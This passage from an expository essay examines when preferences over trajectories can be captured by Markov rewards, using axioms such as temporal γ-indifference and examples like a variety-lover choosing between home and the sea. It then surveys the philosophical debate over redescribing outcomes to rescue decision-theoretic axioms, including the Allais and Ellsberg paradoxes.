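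Γ can be greater than 1 for some steps. Epstein, and R. F. Meyer before him, had ruled this out by assuming that utilities are bounded. If a step has no reward of its own but doubles the value of whatever follows, putting it repeatedly at the beginning of a trajectory worth 1 gives trajectories worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, without bound. Pitis replies that an agent may never be able to repeat the step, just as no chess player can open with the same pawn move three times in a row. There is then no reason to require a utility for the repeated sequence. Pitis requires only that there is discounting in the long run.

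### Temporal γ-indifference

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh return to trajectories and use an axiom they call memorylessness. If L and M are lotteries over what happens next, and τ is any trajectory that leads up to them, then τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M. This axiom gives the formula above, with two numbers for each kind of step instead of one for each trajectory.

Bowling and colleagues combine the ranking and the discount in a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t and all lotteries A and B over finite histories,

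1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

Here a step consists of an observation and an action, t·A is the lottery A with t added to the start of each history, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. The fractions are probabilities.

The simplest case is γ(t) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you spend a week by the sea or a week in the mountains, and one of the two trips must begin with a day of travel. The axiom requires you to be indifferent about which trip begins with the travel day, even if you much prefer the sea. If γ(t) is less than 1, a day of travel makes the difference between the two weeks matter less. In general, the axiom requires t·A to be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B. The lotteries let us state this in terms of preferences, without mentioning utilities.

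Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function u such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the empty history, ε, has a utility of zero. In this equation, r(t) is the reward for step t, γ(t) is the discount it applies to everything later, and h is whatever follows. The rewards are unique except for their unit.

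To derive the equation, let A be the history h for certain and B the empty history. The agent is indifferent between the two sides of the axiom, so their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Since u(ε) = 0, defining the reward as r(t) = u(t) gives the equation. Conversely, the equation implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) for every lottery A. The left side is therefore the same for any two lotteries A and B, and rearranging gives the axiom.

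If we apply the equation repeatedly, a three-step history has utility

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

The agent's preferences determine what kind of sum it maximises. The sum is a plain total if γ is always 1 and an ordinary discounted sum if γ is a smaller constant. A step with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it counts. We can measure γ(t) by comparing the utility of one step with the utility of the same step taken twice. Since u(t) = r(t) and u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), γ(t) is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever the reward isn't zero. If one day at the sea is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9, then γ for a day at the sea is 0.9.

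Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider preferences that depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends. The reward for a step is then the value assigned to the state it leads to minus the value assigned to the state it leaves. Someone who cares only about ending up at the sea could receive 1 for each journey from home to the sea and −1 for each journey back. A utility function over final states can therefore be written as a sum of Markov rewards, provided that the reward for each step can depend on the state where it began.

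### The variety-lover's rewards

Let a step be one day in one place, H for home or S for the sea. For the person who counts the days at the sea, we can use r(H) = 0, r(S) = 1 and γ = 1. For the person who cares only about the second day, each step must also include the date, because a day at the sea earns 0 on the first day and 1 on the second.

The variety-lover has a utility of 1 for HS and SH, and 0 for HH and SS. If Markov rewards existed, the utility of HS would be r(H) + γ(H)u(S), and that of HH would be r(H) + γ(H)u(H). Subtracting the second from the first, and doing the same for SS and SH, we get

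γ(H)(u(S) − u(H)) = 1

γ(S)(u(S) − u(H)) = −1

The same difference, u(S) − u(H), appears in both equations. If it is positive, γ(S) must be negative, and if it is negative, γ(H) must be. But γ is never negative, so no Markov reward exists. This holds whatever utilities the variety-lover gives to one-day histories. Adding the date to each step doesn't help either, because both equations compare the same two ways of spending the second day.

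A negative γ would mean that a step reverses the agent's preferences about the future. A day at the sea does this to the variety-lover, who then wants to go home, though after a day at home they want to go to the sea.

Now suppose that each state at a time also includes where the agent was the day before. There are six kinds of step:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| At home on the first day | 0 |
| At the sea on the first day | 0 |
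| At home after a day at home | 0 |
| At the sea after a day at home | 1 |
| At home after a day at the sea | 1 |
| At the sea after a day at the sea | 0 |

With γ = 1, the rewards add up to the right utility for each of the four trajectories. These rewards are Markov, because each depends only on the latest step as we now describe it. Defining a step as a journey from one place to another, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do, gives the same result, since the journey already includes yesterday's place. But including yesterday's place isn't enough for someone who wants the third day to differ from the first, because when they set out from the sea on the last morning, their best destination depends on where they were two days ago.

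Bowling and colleagues also consider rewards from a designer who observes more than the agent does. A designer who remembers what happened yesterday can reward variety even if the agent can't remember, but the agent still needs that memory to choose well.

### The smallest sufficient memory

In the two-day example, it is easy to see what to add to the state. Economists who model such preferences usually choose what to add themselves, such as a person's wealth or a "habit stock" that records how much consumption the person is used to. Haskell instead derives what to add from the preferences.

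Haskell's model covers a finite number of periods. In each one, a person observes a physical state, which contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, and chooses how much to consume. Their preferences rank combinations of a past and a plan for the future, so they can compare following the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. Haskell groups two histories of the same length together if they end in the same physical state, the person values them equally under every plan for the future, and extending both by the same step always gives longer histories that also belong together. The last condition means that we can remember only a history's group and still work out the new group after each step. Without it, we might merge two histories that we later need to tell apart. Because each grouping depends on how longer histories are grouped, we work backwards from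 the end, where two complete histories belong together if they have the same utility.

Each group is a state in the new model. Haskell proves that any other summary of the past that supports a step-by-step evaluation of these preferences must make at least the same distinctions. For the person who wants to visit both places within thirty days, "home, home, sea" and "sea, home, sea" are in the same group, but "sea, sea, sea" is in another. Finding the best choice for each group gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history. This holds only if histories in the same group always leave the person with the same options. Otherwise, the state must also include whatever determines the options.

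Pitis had grouped histories in a similar way, but required only that the agent rank future policies in the same order after each history in a group. For the person who adds up days at the sea, each such day raises the total by 1 but never changes which future is best, so Pitis's method doesn't have to record it. Haskell's method has to keep a running total if the utility of a plan includes the days already spent.

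Haskell's result also covers more than sums. In each period, one function reduces the uncertain future to a single number, and another combines that number with current consumption. Neither has to be an average or a sum. For a von Neumann-Morgenstern agent with a finite horizon, such a memory makes it easy to write the utility as a sum of rewards. Once the state contains everything that determines the final utility, we can assign the entire utility as a reward in the last period.

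### Rankings of policies

Rewards might not need to match every utility if they lead an agent to behave in the right way. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks can be conveyed to a learning agent through rewards alone. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

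In one of their examples, Alice wants Bob to take different actions in two states, each with the same two possible actions. Two of the four policies are acceptable. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the opposite task, "always go in the same direction", which a Markov reward can't express for the same reason. If always going east and always going west are both optimal, so is going back and forth. Nor can a Markov reward make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

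Alice could settle for a weaker standard, under which every acceptable policy must be better than every unacceptable one, but some acceptable policies may be better than others. She can meet this standard if the only unacceptable policy is to take the second action in both states, since she can give that action a slightly smaller reward. She can't always meet it if Bob's task is to take different actions in the two states. If his actions don't affect which state comes next, the values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others.

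Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that, for a given finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each of Alice's requirements is a linear inequality that the rewards must satisfy.

In their other kind of example, Bob's policy never leaves the first state, and Alice accepts it only if he would have taken a particular action in the second. No reward can express this requirement, because Bob never reaches the second state and so never receives a reward there. Bowling and colleagues reply that the acceptable and unacceptable policies produce exactly the same histories, so an agent with preferences over histories must be indifferent between them. They attribute the other failure, in the task of taking different actions, to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. So more memory helps if Alice cares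 about combinations of actions, but if she cares about what Bob would have done, her utility function has to be defined over more than what happens.

Matching only the optimal policy is much easier. Pitis proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and it has an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount below 1 there is a Markov reward that gives that policy its correct value. On the cliff, with a discount of 0.9, these rewards correctly lead the agent to drop to the low path at once. But under them, staying on the middle path for ever is worth −20 and staying on the high path for ever is worth −30, even though the agent prefers the high path to the middle one. An agent that never finds the optimal policy could therefore choose the worse of two suboptimal ones.

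### When more memory doesn't help

Some preferences have no Markov reward because they violate one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other three, an agent still maximises expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers. The agent compares two lists by the first number where they differ.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this result to sequences of events. Their main case is an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This violates continuity, since no mixture of the terrible outcome and a good one is exactly as good as a mediocre one. If preferences are also memoryless, the formula for utilities keeps its shape:

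u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here e is an event and τ is what follows it. The reward r(e) is now a list of numbers, and Γ(e) is a matrix. With two numbers, one for safety and one for pleasure, the calculation is

safety of e·τ = r₁ + a × (safety of τ)

pleasure of e·τ = r₂ + b × (safety of τ) + c × (pleasure of τ)

where a and c are positive. Later safety can affect the second number, but later pleasure can't affect the first, so no amount of pleasure can make up for danger. In one of their examples, an agent has four steps and faces a 10 percent risk each time it leaves certain states. Where one direction is safer, it should go that way and give up a high reward. Where both directions are equally risky, it should go for the reward. No single number for each state could guide both choices, but the agent doesn't need to remember the past.

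Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose someone wants the most enjoyable day whose expected cost is at most $100. A day at the sea costs $150 and has a value of 10, a day at a local pool costs $50 and has a value of 4, and a day at home costs nothing and has a value of 0. They choose the pool because the sea is too expensive. Now replace each option with an even chance of that option or a day at home. The sea lottery has an expected cost of $75 and an expected value of 5, while the pool lottery has an expected value of only 2, so they choose the sea lottery. Their preference has reversed even though both options were mixed with the same alternative, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained Markov decision processes, which impose such limits on an agent's expected totals.

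Another example is an agent that dislikes variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy, which requires remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That is enough to reproduce the best policy, but a penalty on variance also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce how the agent ranks all lotteries, however the state is defined.

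### Recursions that aren't sums

Adding up rewards is only one way to evaluate a trajectory step by step. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* identifies three conditions under which an agent can calculate the value of its current state from the values of possible next states. First, a summary of the past must be enough to predict the next state. Second, the value of a trajectory must be a combination of the values of its steps, by addition or some other operation. Third, the agent's way of dealing with uncertainty, such as taking the average, must be compatible with that operation.

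Suppose someone judges a holiday by its best day, and each day is worth 0, 1 or 2. If we know what will happen, we can work backwards, because the holiday's value is the larger of today's value and the best value still to come. This method fails when the future is uncertain. If today is worth 1 and tomorrow is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, the best day will be worth 1 or 2, which is 1.5 on average. If tomorrow is certain to be worth 1, the best day will be worth 1. Tomorrow's average value is 1 in both cases, so knowing today's value and the average of what is to come isn't enough to evaluate the holiday.

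We can again solve this by adding to the state, this time the value of the best day so far. The reward for a new day is the amount by which it beats that record, or zero if it doesn't. These rewards add up to the value of the best day, and we can average them as usual. This is the construction r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), with a single number in place of the whole history.

### Is the axiom a demand of rationality?

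Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find memorylessness reasonable. They argue that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures. But, as Haskell observes, a state that is enough for prediction may not be enough for evaluation. The variety-lover's first day doesn't affect where they can go on the second, but they still care about it. Their preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and are no more irrational than not wanting the same dinner every night.

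Dynamic consistency is more plausibly a requirement of rationality, since an agent seems defective if it makes a plan and then rejects it without learning anything new. The variety-lover doesn't have this defect. On the first morning they plan to spend a day at home and then go to the sea, and on the second morning they still want to go. They violate the axiom only if we also require preferences to ignore the past. Pitis lists independence from history as an assumption, separate from the seven axioms of rationality, and defends it mostly on practical grounds. Many learning agents choose based only on the current state, and if a preference depends on the past, we can build an internal state that includes whatever matters.

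That last point seems to rule out temporal γ-indifference as a test of rationality, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which variables a modeller includes in the state. The variety-lover violates the axiom if the state is today's place and satisfies it if the state also includes yesterday's, even though their preferences over trajectories are the same in both cases.

The practical case for Markov rewards is much stronger. Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that rewards for whole histories may not be realistic to learn. Pitis adds that without some structure in its preferences, an agent could learn little from past experience about what to do next. How much we gain from a Markov reward depends on how much memory the preferences require. Someone who only wants to visit both places needs to remember very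 little, but someone who assigned a different, unrelated utility to each trajectory would need to remember the whole history.

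## Can every violation of the axioms be removed by describing outcomes more finely?

Adding yesterday's place to the state gives the variety-lover a Markov reward without changing what they want. Similarly, when someone's preferences seem reasonable but break an axiom, decision theorists can remove the violation by splitting one outcome into two more detailed ones. Philosophers call this redescription, or reindividuation. It works for any preferences, so its critics ask whether the axioms still forbid anything.

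### The polite guest

A guest has first pick from a plate of cake. If there is a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. If there are only the small and the medium slices, she takes the small one. She wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice.

Her choices break the contraction property, which decision theorists also call property α. If you choose an option from a menu, you must still choose it when we take away some of the other options. Writing C(A) for what you choose from menu A,

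if B ⊂ A, x ∈ B and x ∈ C(A), then x ∈ C(B).

This condition is even more basic than transitivity. The guest first chooses the medium slice over the small one, then the small one over the medium, so no ranking of the slices fits both choices.

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gave this example and another in which an acquaintance invites you to tea. You would rather go than stay at home, but when the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you decide to stay at home. The extra slice changed which choice was polite, whereas the offer of cocaine changes what you believe about your host. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether a person's choices are consistent without considering their objectives, values or norms.

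Defenders of the contraction property reply that we have described the options badly. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) spell out this reply in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* With three slices on the plate, the guest can take "the medium slice, leaving a small and a large one". With two, she can take "the medium slice, leaving a small one". These are now different options, and so are the two ways of taking the small slice. Neither menu contains the other, so the contraction property doesn't apply to her two choices and they can't violate it.

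### Outcomes that include the choice

In a later paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people can care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He distinguishes culmination outcomes, which cover only the final result, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process of choice. At a garden party, you might be delighted if your host led you to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to hurry over and take it yourself. You end up in the same chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ.

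Trajectories already contain much of this process. The history in which you walk to the chair alone differs from the one in which your host takes you there. Trajectories also deal with an example by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. If an outcome is only who gets the treat, this violates independence, which requires that when giving it to her daughter is as good as giving it to her son, an even chance of either is equally good. But if outcomes are trajectories, "her son gets the treat after a fair toss" and "her son gets the treat because she picked him" are separate outcomes, and she can prefer the first without violating independence.

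A menu can include things that could have happened but didn't, which a trajectory leaves out. Suppose someone spends both days at home and never checks the trains. Their sequence of places is HH whether the trains are running or on strike. If they value having been free to leave, we have to split HH into two outcomes. We can add the strike to the state, since it is a fact about the world, but it matters to this person only because it would have prevented a journey they didn't make. The argument with Barbara had the same structure, except that the missing fact was what someone else would have done.

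### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Allais published the most famous counterexample to independence in 1953. An agent chooses between lotteries p₁ and q₁, and then between p₂ and q₂, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q₁ | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| p₂ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| q₂ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

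Allais recommended p₁ in the first choice and q₂ in the second. No utility function over sums of money agrees with him. If p₁ has a higher expected utility than q₁, then

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides and adding 0.89u(0) gives

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0)

The left side is the expected utility of p₂, and the right side is that of q₂. So anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers p₁ to q₁ must also prefer p₂ to q₂.

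We can show the clash with independence using another lottery, l, that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Then p₁ is an 11 percent chance of 100 and an 89 percent chance of 100, while q₁ is an 11 percent chance of l and an 89 percent chance of 100. The lotteries p₂ and q₂ are the same as p₁ and q₁, except that the 89 percent chance yields nothing. By independence, someone who chooses p₁ over q₁ prefers 100 for certain to l, while someone who chooses q₂ over p₂ has the opposite preference.

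Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant this as an argument about "the rational man". Many later theorists instead treated it as evidence about how people behave. Allais defended his choices by arguing that it is prudent to take a large sum for certain, but that when nothing is certain it makes sense to accept a slightly higher risk for a much larger prize. He also argued that a 1 percent chance of getting nothing matters more when it is the only such chance than when it comes on top of an 89 percent chance.

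We can redescribe the outcomes so that these reasons become a difference between them. If you choose q₁ and win nothing, you have given up a sure 100 million, whereas if you choose q₂ and win nothing, you probably would have won nothing anyway. We can write 0* for "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million". The first inequality then contains u(0*) instead of u(0), and the second no longer follows from it.

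The new outcome needs a utility, and some figures show how low it has to be. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.5. The agent chooses q₂, because 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 is more than 0.11. To choose p₁ as well, they need

1 > 0.15 + 0.89 + 0.01u(0*)

so u(0*) must be below −4. In other words, the regret has to be more than four times as bad as winning 100 million francs is good. If u(500) is only 1.2, anything below −1 is enough. The redescription makes Allais's choices consistent, but we might doubt that many people who make those choices feel so strongly.

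### When any difference will do

Howard Raiffa described this response to Allais in 1968, without endorsing it, and complained that its flexibility meant "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky generalized the objection in 1975. He argued that if we can interpret outcomes however we like, we can always do so in a way that satisfies the axioms, and the theory then neither predicts nor guides what people do.

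For transitivity, the recipe takes one line. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, considers someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences become

A (instead of B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (instead of C)

and the cycle is gone. We didn't need to know what A, B and C were, or why the person preferred one to another.

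Filipović contrasts two people whose preferences have this form. Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome invented, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Herb wants only a good return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Maurice seems reasonable and Herb doesn't, but describing the outcomes more finely works equally well for both.

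This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rationality consists only of consistency. Broome calls this view moderate Humeanism, after Hume's claim that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean criticises only combinations of preferences, never a single preference on its own. If redescription can make every combination acceptable, a moderate Humean has no grounds for criticising any preferences.

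### Which differences should count?

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice could be one, so Maurice is entitled to distinguish staying at home as a coward from staying at home for a quiet weekend. The mere fact that Volkswagen was also on offer presumably isn't one, so Herb's preferences remain intransitive. Another form of Broome's rule allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ in no justifier.

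Either way, we have to decide which preferences are reasonable before we can apply transitivity. Filipović shows how hard this can be by changing Maurice's reasons. Suppose that if Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen isn't. If it is not a justifier, Maurice may wonder why rationality requires him to ignore something that matters to him. The rule seems to need a list of acceptable feelings that can't be derived from the axioms.

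Schwarz objects for a different reason. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. She chooses x whenever she can, and will pay to get it. On Broome's rule, x and y are the same outcome and must have the same utility, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks this wrongly faults her action, which serves her desires perfectly well, when the fault is in her irrational desire for x over y.

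James Dreier, who wants to defend the Humean view, allows fine distinctions as long as the agent really makes them. After redescription, Maurice ranks "home, without cowardice" above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above "home, as a coward". Transitivity then requires him to prefer "home, without cowardice" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, since staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine the two and say which he likes better. Dreier calls this a non-practical preference. Maurice's original preferences are irrational if he lacks this non-practical preference, or if he hasn't noticed or doesn't care how home compares with that particular alternative.

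Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the comparison Dreier uses for Maurice would be wrong for other people. Mauricette has the same cycle, but for her the special case is Rome, where she gets homesick if she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, and nothing in her story suggests that she prefers home to the mountains, even when staying there isn't cowardly. Dreier could answer that in her case we should split Rome instead of home and then ask different questions. Mamou accepts that he could amend the test to cover every such comparison, but considers this too demanding. With three options offered in pairs, there are six outcomes of the form "A when the alternative is B" and 15 pairs of them, only three of which anyone could face as a choice.

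Maurice could fail Dreier's test by giving the wrong answer about the imaginary choice, so the test does forbid something. It also doesn't need a list of reasonable preferences. But Filipović points out that Herb can pass it too, if he sincerely says that Fiat shares offered next to Renault are better than Volkswagen shares. Whatever someone chooses, some set of non-practical preferences would make the choices transitive, so we can't show that anyone is irrational from their choices alone.

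Mamou thinks decision theory shouldn't settle the matter. The theory assumes that somebody has already described everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say staying at home is one outcome or two, but he can't claim both descriptions are complete. Once he picks one, his preferences are either transitive or not. Mamou would leave the choice of description to a separate theory of representation.

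This separate theory would have to cover many cases. Mamou mentions an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the sure option is that 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. These answers are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, so the theory would need a rule for deciding whether they do.

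Filipović thinks every proposal of this kind faces a dilemma. If the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, even Herb can draw the distinctions he needs. If something else determines it, we need a theory of which concerns are reasonable, and rationality requires more than consistency. Filipović would rather give up redescription and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains but not in others. We would still need a substantive reason to apply it to Herb's investments and not to Maurice's holidays.

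### Working the redescriptions out in full

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules about which distinctions to allow don't address a more basic weakness, which is that redescriptions are usually underdeveloped. A typical redescription labels only one or two outcomes and makes no use of existing theories of regret or politeness. It also saves the axiom only by making it irrelevant to the example. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer the axiom and the new description together to imply the puzzling choice, so they take three examples and develop each redescription with existing tools from decision theory.

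Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, develop a theory of choice under an outside norm. In their framework, we can restate the contraction property so that it compares only the options the norm permits. The polite guest's norm against taking the largest slice permits the small and medium slices when there are three, but only the small one when there are two. The restated property therefore doesn't require her to take the medium slice from the plate of two, because the norm forbids it.

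Baccelli and Mongin count this as a trivial rescue, because the property still has no bearing on her two choices. But the restated property can constrain other choices. Suppose she takes the medium slice from a plate of small, medium and large slices, but takes the small one when an enormous slice replaces the large one. The norm permits the small and medium slices both times, so this pair of choices violates the restated property.

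For the invitation to tea, they use a theory in which an option can be a set of possible outcomes. At first, "go and have tea" could mean tea in a house with cocaine or in one without. After the second offer, you know which it is, so the option has changed from a set of two outcomes to a set of one, and the first menu isn't part of the second. This connects the example to a general theory of choice under uncertainty, but the contraction property is again satisfied only because it doesn't apply to these two menus.

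Allais's lotteries are harder. What the agent would regret depends on what the other lottery would have paid, so we assume that the same draw from 100 numbered balls determines the payoff of both.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The relevant axiom is now Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states of nature, replacing that outcome with another shared one must not change which act you prefer. The second pair of acts differs from the first only in the shared outcome for balls 12–100, so Allais's choices violate the principle.

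Someone who fears regret will also think about balls 1–10, where choosing p₁ means missing out on 500. Suppose they choose the lottery with the smaller maximum regret, using the same utilities as before. The maximum regret is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for p₁, if one of the first ten balls is drawn, and 1 for q₁, if ball 11 is drawn, so they choose p₁. But the figures for p₂ and q₂ are also 0.5 and 1, so they choose p₂ as well. The redescription relied on ball 11 causing regret after q₁ but not after q₂, although the other lottery would have paid 100 in both cases. More elaborate theories of regret that compare the lotteries ball by ball give the same result. One well-known version reproduces Allais's choices, but it assumes that each lottery has its own independent draw, and it violates the sure-thing principle.

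Disappointment depends instead on how what you get compares with what the same lottery could have given you. The average winnings are 100 for p₁, 139 for q₁, 11 for p₂ and 50 for q₂, so getting nothing is a bigger disappointment after q₁ than after q₂. Baccelli and Mongin claim that an agent who looks only at each lottery's worst result will make Allais's choices. This seems mistaken, because the worst result of q₂ is 50 below its average and that of p₂ is only 11 below, so such an agent would choose p₂.

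Their conclusion still holds if the agent takes averages instead. Suppose that a prize x million below the average reduces utility by 0.01√x. Then p₁ is worth 1 and q₁ about 0.983, while p₂ is worth about 0.080 and q₂ about 0.086. This agent chooses p₁ and q₂, as Allais recommended, but violates the sure-thing principle. Changing the prize for balls 12–100 lowers the average winnings, which makes drawing ball 11 less disappointing.

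According to Baccelli and Mongin, redescribing the outcomes in terms of regret keeps the principle but loses Allais's choices, while redescribing them in terms of disappointment keeps the choices but loses the principle. This is true if the principle applies to sums of money. But the disappointed agent still maximises the expected value of a function of the prize and the average winnings. If we treat each pair of prize and average winnings as an outcome, "100 after expecting 100" differs from "100 after expecting 139", and p₁ and q₁ have no shared outcome for balls 12–100. The principle then holds trivially, as the contraction property did for the guest. The drawback is that this creates more of Savage's impossible acts, such as one that is certain to pay nothing to someone who expected 139 million.

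### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example is a violation of the sure-thing principle that doesn't involve regret. In a simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. You draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| f₂ | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| g₂ | 0 | $100 | $100 |

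Ellsberg preferred f₁ to g₁ and g₂ to f₂. The pairs differ only in the shared prize for yellow, so these preferences break the sure-thing principle. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences either, because the first suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". Ellsberg's explanation was that people prefer bets with known odds. The chance of red is exactly ⅓ and the chance of black or yellow is ⅔, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to ⅔.

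Here it helps to describe the states of nature more finely. The original table lists only the colour of the ball, but you are also uncertain about what is in the urn. Suppose the balls are numbered and ball 1 is always red. There are four possible urns, RBB, RBY, RYB and RYY, and three balls you could draw from each, so there are twelve states. Several theorists have developed models in which the agent works out the expected utility of a bet for each urn, applies a curved function to each result, and averages over the urns.

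For example, suppose that winning has utility 1 and losing 0, that the urns are equally likely, as are the balls within each urn, and that the curved function is the square root. Bet f₁ has a ⅓ chance of winning whichever urn it is, so it is worth √⅓ ≈ 0.58. Bet g₁ has a chance of ⅔, ⅓, ⅓ or 0, depending on the urn, so it is worth the average of their square roots, about 0.49. Bet g₂ always has a ⅔ chance and is worth about 0.82, while f₂ has a chance of ⅓, ⅔, ⅔ or 1 and is worth about 0.80. The agent therefore prefers f₁ to g₁ and g₂ to f₂, as Ellsberg did.

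Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of the three cases. The model implies Ellsberg's choices, and the sure-thing principle applies meaningfully to uncertainty about both the urn and the ball. But the outcomes are still $100 and nothing, so the model doesn't achieve this by describing outcomes more finely. The agent also no longer maximises expected utility over the twelve states, because of the curved function between the two averages. Kreps and Porteus's theory has a similar function, which lets people care about when they learn a result. Defending expected utility in this way therefore requires a slight change to its original form.

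### Constraining the utility function

Schwarz thinks the two sides mostly disagree about words. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they define utility over goods or money and get testable laws from the assumption that people maximise it. Philosophers usually want an account of how to pursue any goals at all. For them, a utility function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, including fairness, safety and regret. On that understanding, Allais's choices show only that the person making them cares about something besides money.

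He therefore rejects all substantive limits on redescription, and accepts that the theory will then fit any behaviour. He denies that this makes the choice of outcomes arbitrary. We can let each outcome be a complete possible world, or a proposition that settles everything the agent cares about. Either rule fixes the outcomes in advance. He also thinks it is wrong to treat sums of money as the natural description and everything else as a redescription, since nobody has shown why money alone should be a good way to represent what people want.

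Schwarz suggests that anyone who does want predictions can keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. Richard Pettigrew has done this for Lara Buchak's theory, in which people give extra weight to risk. Mongin and Baccelli call the idea "utterly unpractical" for regret, and Schwarz admits that defining utility over goods and changing the rule instead might be more convenient in some applications.

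In simple cases, at least, it is easy to see how the constraints would work. An agent who assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 to nothing, 100 million and 500 million, and always assigns −5 to "nothing, after giving up a sure 100 million", makes both of Allais's choices. Suppose the risk in q₁ is now halved, so that the chance of nothing is 0.5 percent and the chance of 100 million is 89.5 percent. The gamble is worth 0.15 + 0.895 − 0.025 = 1.02, which is more than the 1 the agent would get for certain, so the agent should take it. If the agent refuses, we have to reject this utility function, but not the rule that the agent maximises expected utility.

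## Does any behaviour at all maximise some utility function over trajectories?

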